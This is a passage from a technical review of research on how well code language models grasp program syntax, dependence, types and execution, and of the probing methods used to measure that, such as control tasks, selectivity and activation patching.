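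In three of the tasks, the model had to write out a complete structure: the syntax tree, the control-flow graph, or the call graph, which records which functions call which. These answers are hard to score because a model's tree never quite matches a parser's. A parser typically produces seven or eight levels with many technical nodes, while a model writes three or four and may use different names for the same thing.

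Ma and colleagues therefore simplified both trees before comparing them. Their program removed the technical nodes and mapped the rest to 15 categories, such as assignment, branch, loop and return. It then calculated three errors, each between 0 and 1, for missing statements, missing keywords and wrong structure. An answer passed if these errors were at most 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, with slightly higher limits for C. A model's tree for the function `f` that placed `c = b` after the `if` instead of inside it would have every statement and keyword but the wrong structure.

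The score for control-flow graphs works in a similar way, with limits of 0.40 for superfluous jumps, 0.25 for invented kinds of jump and 0.45 for a wrong overall shape. In both tasks, an answer can pass with some mistakes, so a 90% pass rate on syntax trees doesn't mean that 90% of the trees are correct. A compiler could not work with a parser that made such mistakes.

By this automatic score, GPT-5 passed on 92% of the trees. The best model passed on 91% of the control-flow graphs, but no model passed on more than 72% of the call graphs. The researchers set much stricter limits for call graphs (0.22, 0.12 and 0.25) because they considered a wrong call more harmful to later analyses. The lower pass rate is therefore weak evidence that call graphs are harder for the models.

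For six of the models, two experts also judged whether a reader could understand the program's structure from drawings of the trees and graphs. The experts agreed on 94 to 98% of the answers. The automatic score matched their joint judgment on only 80% of the trees, 78% of the control-flow graphs and 70% of the call graphs, so the experts' ratings are the better evidence.

### A gap that closes in newer models

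The table shows the percentage of the 75 programs on which each model passed according to the experts:

| Model | Syntax tree | Control flow | Call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B (2023) | 49 | 21 | 49 |
| Code Llama 70B (2024) | 83 | 76 | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 96 | 92 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-5-codex (2025) | 97 | 97 | 96 |

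Code Llama 13B was 28 percentage points worse at control flow than at syntax. GPT-5-codex did equally well at both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better at control flow. These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the order of syntax, static semantics and execution reflects "fundamental rather than transient" limitations.

Ma and colleagues base that conclusion on finding the same order across model families and sizes. But they also report that the best models outperform mid-tier ones three- to fivefold in static analysis, which would suggest that better models can overcome much of the weakness. Their figures, however, show a difference this large only between the best and the weakest models. On control flow, GPT-5-codex passed 4.6 times as often as Code Llama 13B, but only 1.3 times as often as Code Llama 70B.

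However, the programs in this test were very short. The 75 used for trees and control flow average about 14 lines each (1,059 in total), and the researchers wrote them to cover basic features of each language. The best models score so close to perfect that any remaining gap might appear only on longer programs.

The other syntax test used real code. The models received 32 formulas for calculating financial rewards and had to find the matching expressions in Solidity programs, where the variables had different names. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 32, Code Llama 70B found 11, and Code Llama 13B found none. Code Llama 13B could write an acceptable syntax tree for about half of the short programs, so it probably failed here more because of the long input or the required answer format than because it lacked knowledge of how expressions work.

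### Data dependence and pointers in real programs

To test data dependence, Ma and colleagues took 1,210 pairs of variables from 38 real projects and asked models whether the value of one variable depended on the other. They also tested taint analysis, which matters for security, by asking whether a user of the program could influence a variable. In both tasks the models could answer yes, no or unknown, and unknown counted as no. Answers were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

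In pointer analysis, the model had to list the variables a pointer might refer to. A pointer is a variable in C that holds the memory address of another variable. The score is the number of variables in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If a pointer may refer to `a` or `b` and the model lists only `a`, it scores 0.5.

The last column below is for a task in which the model had to recognise whether two versions of a program always behave the same when run.

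| Model | Data dependence | Taint | Pointers | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Code Llama 70B (2024) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| StarChat (2023) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
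| Code Llama 13B (2023) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The highest F1 scores for data dependence were 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did no better than StarChat, a chat version of StarCoder. Middling scores are weak evidence of ability, because a model could get one by always answering yes. Half the samples were positive, so such a model would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Only five of the 21 models scored above 0.75 on data dependence, and five scored above 0.67 on taint.

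Results also varied widely between projects. On data dependence, some models scored an F1 of 0 on one project and 1 on another. Models did better on Java libraries, where values often move in simple patterns, than on Solidity programs that call one another. Common mistakes were missing dependencies that ran through several steps and treating two variables as dependent because they appeared together.

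Pointers give the clearest sign of a real weakness in the 2025 models. GPT-5-mini had the best score, 0.55. That is about four times Code Llama 13B's score but less than twice the roughly 0.3 that many mid-tier models reached. Answers for individual pointers tended to be completely right or completely wrong. This is partly to be expected, since many pointers have only one target, and an answer that names a single variable can't then be partly right.

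### Questions about running code

Ma and colleagues summarize the models' performance on execution as below 70%, but the last column of the table is inconsistent with this. The task in that column comes from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program to check whether their tests notice. Some changes make no difference to the program's result. In `f`, for example, replacing `c > b` with `c >= b` matters only when the two are equal, and then the new version sets `c` to the value it already has.

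The test used 200 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.925, higher than any model scored on data dependence, taint or pointers, so the supposed order of difficulty does not hold here either.

Nearly all the high scores came from models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.92 with examples in the prompt, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o. Even the fairly small gpt-oss-20b, another reasoning model, reached 0.83. On this task, such training seems to have mattered more than anything else Ma and colleagues compared, though they describe its benefit for execution tasks as marginal.

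The low figures come from the other execution task, on flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. The model had to choose the cause from 13 options, such as network delays or random numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, 43%, on a version that used descriptions of the tests instead of the full code. The best score on the other version was about 33%. Random guessing would be right only 8% of the time, so these scores are not comparable with 50% on a yes-or-no question. The task had only 65 cases, and the cause of a flaky test can lie in the computer or network it runs on, which the model has no information about.

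The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on equivalent programs by 6.5 percentage points but raised o1-mini's by 23. Telling o1-mini to play a particular role raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. A weak answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Newer benchmarks still find that models have trouble reasoning about execution. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on different implementations of the same function and on the values variables take while a program runs. It found that the models' answers were not robust to changes in implementation and that models often relied on shortcuts instead of following the execution. *CodeGlance* found that seven models did substantially worse when they had to reason about unfamiliar functions, and that long executions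 and complex control flow made the task harder.

### Naming dependent statements

Results on control and data dependence vary greatly with how much the model has to write. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics*, asked four models to list every pair of dependent statements in a program. For `f`, the correct answer is one control-dependent pair and three data-dependent pairs. The researchers tested each model on programs it had written itself, so that unfamiliar code would not put it at a disadvantage, and used Joern to produce the reference answers.

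The table gives precision and recall, in that order, as percentages:

| Model | Control, Java | Control, Python | Data, Java | Data, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B (2023) | 25 / 24 | 44 / 42 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 29 / 29 | 56 / 54 | 11 / 5 | 3 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (2023) | 31 / 31 | 39 / 33 | 12 / 4 | 15 / 5 |
| MagicCoder 6.7B (2023) | 30 / 29 | 32 / 31 | 3 / 1 | 5 / 2 |

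All four models did far better on control dependence than on data dependence. DeepSeek-Coder, the best on data dependence, found only 4 to 5% of the data-dependent pairs, and only 12 to 15% of the pairs it named were correct. Nguyen and colleagues point out that keywords and blocks mark control dependence in the text, while data dependence can be less visible. Probes that read single relations from hidden states also did better on control dependence.

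Still, recall of 1 to 5% is suspiciously low for models that can write working programs. MagicCoder, for example, wrote a function that sorts some elements of a list, then answered that it had no data dependence, even though the code sets, uses and increases counters. The researchers deliberately kept their prompts simple, so the model may have misinterpreted the term. It also had to identify statements by line number, and Ma and colleagues found line numbers in models' answers too unreliable to score.

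*CORE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes it easier to separate a model's knowledge from the form of its answer. It has 12,553 tasks built from 180 functions in C/C++, Java and Python, each 21 to 100 lines long, with dependences checked by hand. The paper compares ten models on a smaller set of 1,584 tasks. The benchmark tests control dependence, data dependence and information flow, which combines the two. In `f`, for instance, `b` influences the result through both the assignment in statement 3 and the comparison in statement 2.

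Their prompts defined each relation and gave five to seven worked examples. The model first had to decide whether one element depended on another, possibly through several steps. If it answered yes, it had to write out the chain of steps. In a separate task, it had to list everything on which an element depended, and an answer counted only if the list was complete and free of errors. The table shows the results for six of the models:

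| Model | Yes or no (F1, %) | Correct chain (%) | Correct full list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 93 | 73 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 92 | 84 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 86 | 58 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | 82 | 57 | 26 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74 | 44 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 69 | 28 | 3 |

A model that always answered yes would get an F1 of about 64%, so Llama 3.1 could barely tell dependent from independent elements. The best models could tell them apart reliably, but they got at most about half of the full lists right.

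Full lists are difficult partly because they are long. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76% of the lists right for control dependence (where the correct lists averaged 4.0 items), 49% for data dependence (7.7 items) and 27% for information flow (17.0 items). If it got each item right 93% of the time, independently of the others, about 75%, 57% and 29% of its lists would be correct. Control dependence could therefore look easier mostly because its lists are shorter. On yes-or-no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% for control dependence and 89% for data dependence, while o3 scored higher for data dependence.

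Accuracy on chains fell by 24 to 45% between functions with few conditions and functions with many, but by only 9 to 16% between short and long functions. Models also had trouble when the source of a dependence came later in the text than its target. This happens in loops, where a statement near the end can set a value that an earlier statement uses on the next pass. On such questions, Claude 3.7's F1 dropped by 49.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models have a left-to-right bias. This fits the way decoders process text, although a prompted model has the whole function in its input before it answers.

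The newest models in these tests of dependence, control flow and pointers date from 2025, and scores had been rising quickly with each generation, so these results don't establish the limits of late-2026 models.

### Edits that should change the answer

Nguyen and colleagues also tested for knowledge of dependence without asking about it directly. In a set of experiments called EMPICA, they edited a program and checked whether the model's answers changed. Four kinds of edit preserved the program's behaviour: turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping the branches of an `if` while negating its condition, renaming variables and reordering parameters. Four others changed it: negating a condition, removing a condition, replacing an arithmetic operator and deleting the statement that defines a variable.

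A model that understands the program should keep its answer after a harmless edit and change it after one that alters the behaviour. The researchers call the first property robustness and the second sensitivity. Robustness is the average similarity between the answers before and after harmless edits, and sensitivity is one minus that similarity for the other edits. The table shows how far the answers stayed the same, averaged over the four models:

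| Task | After harmless edits | After edits that alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the code (similarity) | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Name the method, Java | 62% | 46% |
| Name the method, Python | 48% | 41% |
| Predict the output | 64% | 53% |

The models' summaries hardly distinguished between the two kinds of edit. In one example, Code Llama wrote a correct test for prime numbers. After the researchers negated both its conditions, the function returned false for every number from 2 upward, but Code Llama still described it as a test for primes. It apparently relied more on the general shape of the code and the name `isPrime` than on what the conditions did.

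On the other tasks, answers changed only 7 to 16 percentage points more often after the edits that altered behaviour. This measure probably understates what the models know. Suppose an edit replaces `a - 1` with `a + 1` in `f`. The call `f(10, 3)` returns 3 either way, so a model that understood the code perfectly would predict the same output and lose points for sensitivity. The method also checks only whether two answers agree, not whether either is right.

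Of the harmless edits, renaming variables had the strongest effect. After the researchers renamed variables in Java programs, DeepSeek-Coder suggested the same method name as before in only 34% of cases, compared with 72 to 80% after the others. This agrees with Lucchetti and Guha's experiments, in which renaming a variable could make a model mispredict the variable's type.

DeepSeek-Coder models with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters had nearly the same robustness and sensitivity within each task. The larger models may still have given better answers, since neither measure depends on correctness. The models were somewhat more robust on programs they had written correctly. After harmless edits to these programs, 84% of the models' suggested method names stayed similar, compared with 77% for incorrect programs.

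### Asking for types

Type inference was the first part of static semantics on which prompted models did well. *The Emergence of Large Language Models in Static Analysis* (Venkatesh, Sabu and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models with TypeEvalPy, a set of 154 short Python programs with 845 types to infer. GPT-4 got 775 right, or 92%, and the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama Instruct got 699. HeaderGen, a conventional analysis tool, got 563.

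Three other Code Llama models, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, got none right. These were the Python versions, which Meta had trained on additional Python code but not to follow instructions. The models' failure to answer in a usable form, a frequent problem in the study, explains the zeros much better than a lack of knowledge does, since extra training on Python is very unlikely to have erased what a model knew about Python types. The researchers had stopped asking for JSON directly and instead converted the models' plain-language answers into it, but even this did not work for every model.

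Conventional tools were better than GPT-4 at constructing call graphs. PyCG found 250 of 284 calls, and GPT-4 found 180. When the task also required tracking the order of statements, HeaderGen found 327 of 355 calls and GPT-4 found only 70. A variable in Python can refer to one function and later to another, so the model has to follow the program's assignments to determine which function a call will run. Inferring a type often doesn't require this, because a variable's name or a familiar operation is enough of a clue.

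*An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph Analysis* (Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models and included 77,268 automatically generated type questions. The models again did better than conventional tools on types and worse on call graphs, this time in JavaScript as well as Python.

Types are harder to infer in whole projects than in short test programs, because the evidence for a type may be in another file. *TypyBench* (2025) found that models' predictions for entire Python projects were mostly similar to the correct types, but often inconsistent with one another and weak on complex nested types. For example, a model might declare that a function returns text but treat the result as a number elsewhere.

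Models predict types better when the prompt includes relevant code from other functions, as in *TypePro* (2026). With that code added, GPT-4.1 predicted exactly the right type in 88.9% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 88.7% and the large Qwen3 Coder in 83.8%. openPangu, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached 59.6%, but it differs from the others in training as well as size.

*Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) offers a rare comparison between a small model and large ones on the same task, using 12 real Python projects. The most accurate of the existing specialized tools was TypeT5, which builds on the small encoder-decoder CodeT5, at 69.3%. Aider, a general coding assistant that uses a large language model, reached up to 84.1%. The two systems differ in more than model size, since Aider can search the whole project for relevant code, while TypeT5 receives a narrower selection.

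Oh and colleagues then built a system, SALT, that leaves the easier types to a conventional analysis, which works in two directions. If a program calls `f(10, 3)`, the parameters `a` and `b` can be integers. If a function passes its own parameter to another function that accepts only text, the parameter is probably text as well. SALT asks the language model only about functions that remain unclear, starting with those whose types would determine the most other types, and adds the types it has already found to the prompt.

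Across three language models (Gemma 4, gpt-oss and GLM-4.7), SALT was on average 3.5% more accurate than Aider with the same model, and it made 35.7% fewer calls to the model. With OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5, SALT cut the estimated cost by about three quarters but improved accuracy only slightly. The small gain in accuracy suggests that GPT-5.5 could already infer most of the types that the analysis supplied.

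## Does a weak probe score mean that the knowledge is missing?

Some researchers take a weak probe score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) does so for code models much smaller than today's large language models. In one model, built to find code fragments that do the same thing, a probe recovered syntax-tree details with only 8% accuracy. The paper concludes that such models either lack the capacity to represent a language's full syntax or don't need it for their task. Anand and colleagues likewise concluded that large models encode less about code than small ones. Ma and colleagues, however, think that large decoders have semantic knowledge in a form that is hard to read.

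A weak probe score can hardly mean that the information is literally missing. A model's first hidden states identify every token and its position, so they determine the whole program, and a parser could work out the syntax tree from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The question is therefore how much of the analysis the model has already done and how much it leaves to the probe. A simple probe may miss analysis that the model has done, while a powerful one may do the analysis itself.

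### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to detect the second error. Their main example is labelling English words by part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Context doesn't help predict these labels, and no language model has learned them, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

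Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows results in percent for ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the second task, the probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's syntax tree.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
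| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the larger one can also learn nearly 93% of a set of arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On the parent task, the larger probe learned the arbitrary labels slightly better than the real ones. It still beat the bilinear probe on the real task by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that some information about syntax trees is stored in a form that a bilinear probe can't use. They advise restricting non-linear probes rather than abandoning them. A small hidden layer, less training data or a penalty on large weights could all raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, didn't consistently raise it.

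The same idea applies to code. In token syntax tagging, a control task would assign each distinct token one of the 36 labels at random, so `c` might always be labelled "while statement". A probe that only recognised the token `c` would do well on this task but badly on the real one, where the label of `c` depends on context.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. This is a reason to be cautious about the peaks in the early layers of StarCoder and Code Llama, because early layers are close to the token vectors and a probe can easily exploit names and keywords there.

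Selectivity has weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike real ones, because each word always has the same label and memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, and a model can have low selectivity simply because its hidden states make words easy to recognise.

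*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure at every stage of training, in both of the language models it examined. But selectivity rose steadily during training, so the models were apparently learning something about both properties. Low selectivity, like low accuracy, therefore does not prove that the knowledge is missing.

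*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) describes another correction, "sensitivity", which is a layer's score minus the score at layer 0. By this measure, Wan and colleagues' result for CodeBERT on Python is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorize needs a longer description, and researchers do not have to tune the probe for selectivity.

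### Controls in studies of code

The main probing studies of code have used a variety of comparisons:

| Study | Classifier | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troshin and Chirkova | Mainly linear | Simple baseline for each task; BERT |
| AST-Probe | Linear projection | Random weights; RoBERTa |
| Karmakar and Robbes | Linear | BERT |
| Ma and colleagues, 2024 | Small neural network | The other code models |
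| Gorgone and Carcassi | Linear | Same probe with random labels |
| Vasson and colleagues | Linear | Classifiers that use only names or code |

Gorgone and Carcassi come closest to running a control task, but their random-label probe evidently did no better than guessing on the type tests. Apparently the labels followed no rule that a probe could memorize and apply to new programs. Subtracting that probe's accuracy therefore corrects for chance but doesn't measure how much a probe could have learned by itself. Vasson and colleagues' text classifiers are a stricter test because they show how accurate a classifier can be using surface clues alone.

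A control has to match the shortcut it is meant to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the position of a hidden state revealed part of the answer. One control gave every position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so a probe could learn only how common each label was there. The real probes did better than this second control in all 50 comparisons.

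Ma and colleagues' test of syntax node pairs needs a similar control, because nearby tokens usually belong to the same unit. One could shuffle the labels among pairs of tokens that are equally far apart. If the probe scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, the difference would have to come from something other than distance.

### How width affects the probe

The wider a model's hidden states, the more weights a probe has to fit. A linear classifier needs one weight for each number in the hidden state and each label, plus a constant for each label. For token tagging with 36 labels, that makes:

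| Model | Numbers per token | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 768 | 27,684 |
| Code Llama 7B | 4,096 | 147,492 |
| StarCoder | 6,144 | 221,220 |

Ma and colleagues' classifier was a small neural network, but its first layer grows in the same way.

A linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labelling of its training examples, even a random one, if the examples are in general position and outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state by no more than one. That limit is 769 examples for CodeBERT and 6,145 for StarCoder. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) is well below its limit, with 444 programming tasks and 2,560-dimensional hidden states. A perfect fit to its training data would not show that the hidden states encode correctness, so the evidence has to come from tasks the classifier has not seen.

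The width of a model's hidden states can therefore distort a comparison in either direction. If training data is scarce, a probe on wide hidden states can fit accidental patterns and do worse on new programs, so its score understates what the large model encodes. With plentiful data, the probe can use its additional weights to learn the task itself, which can make the score too high. Ma and colleagues' results do not show which effect was stronger.

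However, width is unlikely to fully explain why large models had no clear advantage. CodeT5+ had no clear advantage either, although its hidden states have only about a thousand numbers, roughly a third more than CodeBERT's. But at 770 million parameters, CodeT5+ is much smaller than StarCoder, so this is only one piece of evidence against width as the full explanation.

Researchers can reduce the models' hidden states to the same width. Hewitt and Liang made their linear probe project ELMo's hidden states down to ten dimensions. Its accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%, while its accuracy on random labels fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) instead selects the most useful numbers in a hidden state, retrains the classifier on those and measures selectivity again. Researchers can also repeat the test with increasing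 amounts of training data. If StarCoder's score is still rising when CodeBERT's has levelled off, StarCoder's lower score reflects a shortage of training examples.

### Syntax and meaning at different depths

A probe can also score poorly because it reads the wrong layer. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) to predict the type of syntax-tree node each token belongs to. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum at layer 9 of 32 in Llama (about 28% of the way through) and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen (about 56%), and then rose again toward the output.

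Probe scores for StarCoder and Code Llama recover in the late layers, so the earlier layers with low scores must still hold the syntax, or at least the tokens needed to work it out again. The paper suggests that the middle layers represent syntax more abstractly and that the last layers restore the details because the model has to write valid code.

To test for meaning, the researchers replaced the variable names in a program with random strings and ran the program's tests to confirm that it still worked. They averaged each version's hidden states over all tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. They also compared solutions to the same problem in different languages. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen, and the low points for syntax fall within these ranges.

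High cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, compared randomly paired programs and found average similarities of 0.74 to 0.97 in Code Llama 7B, depending on the layer, and 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The vectors share a dominant direction, so even unrelated programs have high similarity. Program length also matters, because similarity was lower between languages whose solutions differ more in length.

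Diera and colleagues therefore subtracted the average vector, limited the programs to 200 to 800 characters, and compared solutions to the same problem with solutions to different problems. The difference was still clearest in the intermediate to late layers. This supports the view that the middle layers of a large decoder represent what a program does, although the exact layers in Llama and Qwen remain uncertain.

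Their probe results agree. They trained linear probes to predict tags for the kind of problem a program solves, such as graphs or sorting. Scores peaked 50 to 60% of the way through Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then gradually declined. StarEncoder, a 145-million-parameter encoder, scored lower, and its scores varied less across layers. This is a rare case in which large decoders beat a small encoder on the same semantic probe, but problem tags are closer to a program's topic than to its control flow or dependences. The decoders' greater width could also have raised their scores.

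A peak at mid-depth is compatible with Ma and colleagues' shallow peaks for relations between statements. A few layers may be enough to detect the clues that link two statements, but a program's purpose depends on many statements at once, so it should become clear in later layers.

The results for individual tokens are harder to reconcile. Ma and colleagues found that token tagging generally improved with depth, while the newer study found node types easiest to predict in the earliest layers. The labels may explain the difference. The node type of a token such as `for` or `+` is largely predictable from the token itself, whereas Ma and colleagues chose labels that depend on the token's surroundings. Their non-linear classifier may also have recovered information from the middle layers that a linear one missed, and the two studies used different models and programs. A control task based on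 token identity would help test the first explanation, because it should lower the early peak if that peak comes mainly from recognising tokens.

### What the model's later layers can use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that an outside classifier can extract information from a model. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's own later layers could do the same. They gave 16 decoders of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters short Python programs whose result was a single digit. For a call such as `f(8, 3)`, the prompt ended just before the answer, 3.

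At each layer, the researchers took the hidden state of the prompt's last token and used a linear probe to predict the digit from it. They also copied that hidden state into the same layer of a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and tested whether the remaining layers could produce the digit. Because the shortened prompt alone made certain digits more likely, they subtracted its scores from the result.

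In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024), the probe first found the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before both methods succeeded at the same layer. This gap is about 38% of the model's depth, and it ranged from 24 to 42% across the 16 models. Depending on the type of program, the probe first succeeded after 10 to 19% of the layers, and both methods first succeeded at the same layer after 42 to 52%. The result was stable when the researchers required success at two or three consecutive layers, so lucky guesses at single layers do not explain the gap.

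A high probe score in a shallow layer may therefore reflect information that the model cannot yet use. The effect was strong in programs with nested function calls. As the nesting depth rose from one to three, the probe found the answer at about the same layer, but the share of programs in which both methods succeeded and the model then answered correctly fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

The early successes could partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model had computed. One group of programs only passes a value along unchanged, so the right digit is already in the text. The probe succeeded earliest on this group, after about 10% of the layers. It may have learned to pick out a likely digit before the model had traced the value. Chen and colleagues' reliability checks show that the classifiers had converged and that the averages were precise, but they do not rule out this explanation.

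A linear probe may also miss information that the model can use. The probe succeeded first, or at the same layer as the other method, in 74.2% of programs. In some of the others, the later layers could probably use a hidden state that the probe could not read, though lucky guesses among ten digits would give the same result.

Copying a hidden state is also an incomplete test of whether the model uses the information in it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, there were 8,255 programs for which no layer passed both methods, yet the model answered 17.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. For programs that only pass a value along, and in which the probe had succeeded at some layer, it answered 41.1% correctly. In a normal run, later layers can still use information from the code, but the shortened prompt removes the code.

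### Checks for a fair comparison of readouts

To find out whether StarCoder represents data dependence less clearly than CodeBERT, researchers would have to give both models the same programs and labels. The unrelated pairs of statements should often share a variable name and be as far apart as the related ones. Otherwise the result could reflect names and distances rather than data dependence.

The probe has to read each model at a suitable position, which for StarCoder means a token after both statements. Reporting only the best layer's score can also favor StarCoder, because it has 40 layers to CodeBERT's 12 and so has more chances of a high score by luck. The study of code correctness above avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer on one part of the data and measures the score on another.

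The probe should compress both models' hidden states to the same number of dimensions and learn which directions to keep, because the directions in which StarCoder's hidden states vary most may be unrelated to dependence. Each score should come with the score on a control task, the score for a copy of the model with random weights, and a curve showing how the score changes with more training data.

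A low score from a linear probe alone is not enough to show that knowledge is missing, since Anand and colleagues' clusters suggest that flat boundaries do not separate relations perfectly. One way to check is to repeat the analysis with a non-linear probe, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did in small models trained on artificial tasks. The pattern was nearly the same, so the restriction to linear probes had not caused the original result. The paper's control probes stayed at the level expected from position alone, about 24% on a bracket-matching task, while the real probes reached 100%.

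If StarCoder still scored lower after all these checks, we could reasonably conclude that it represents data dependence less explicitly than CodeBERT does. That would not show whether StarCoder can use the relation, but Chen and colleagues' method could help test this. CodeBERT does not write out answers, so using the method to compare the two models would require a different task, such as filling in a hidden variable name.

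## Does the difference come from size or from architecture?

Even with a fair probe, comparing StarCoder and CodeBERT can't show why they differ. StarCoder has about 124 times as many parameters, eight times as many numbers in each hidden state and more than three times as many layers. It was also trained on far more code, and it learned to predict the next token instead of masked ones. Its attention is one-way, so a token's hidden state can't include information from later text. Any of these differences could raise or lower a probe score, and some could cancel out. For example, if size helps and one-way attention hurts, the two models could score similarly.

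Experiments on English text have separated some of these causes and found that the type of model matters even at equal size. Nobody appears to have run such experiments on program structure. Within families of code models, greater size improves performance on coding tasks more clearly than it improves probe scores.

### What one-way attention rules out

In a program of n tokens, an encoder's attention can carry information directly from any token to any other, which gives n(n − 1) ordered pairs. A decoder's attention can carry it only from earlier tokens to later ones, which is half of those pairs. In a program of 200 tokens, that is 19,900 pairs out of 39,800.

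The decoder keeps one of the two pairs that any two tokens form, so it can still link them, but only at the later one. The function `f` from the first section shows what this means for early tokens:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = a - 1      # (1)
    if c > b:      # (2)
        c = b      # (3)
    return c       # (4)
```

| Token | Fact about it | Where the text settles it |
|---|---|---|
| `a` in the parameter list | It must support subtraction | Statement 1 |
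| `b` in the parameter list | The function may return its value | Statement 4 |
| `c` in statement 1 | It is the target of an assignment | The next token, `=` |
| `c` in statement 1 | Its value may be replaced before the return | Statement 3 |
| `if` | It controls only one statement | `return`, which is indented less |
| `c` in statement 2 | It is part of a comparison | The next token, `>` |

A decoder can compute all six facts by the end of the function, but it cannot store them at the tokens in the left column.

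Two of the facts in the table are syntactic and depend on the next token, which puts decoders at a disadvantage in some of the syntax tests. In Ma and colleagues' token tagging, the correct label for the `c` in `c > b` is "binary expression", but a decoder computes that token's hidden state before it reaches `>`. The tree-distance test in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* has the same problem, because `c` is at different distances from `if` in `if c:` and `if c > b:`, although the two texts are identical up to `c`.

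A decoder can still make an informed guess, since it is trained to predict the next token. In that test, CodeGen got 68% of the pairs of keywords and identifiers right at both distances, while CodeT5 got 78% and 66%. One-way attention could therefore explain some of the large decoders' low syntax scores, but it does not seem to limit them severely.

### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

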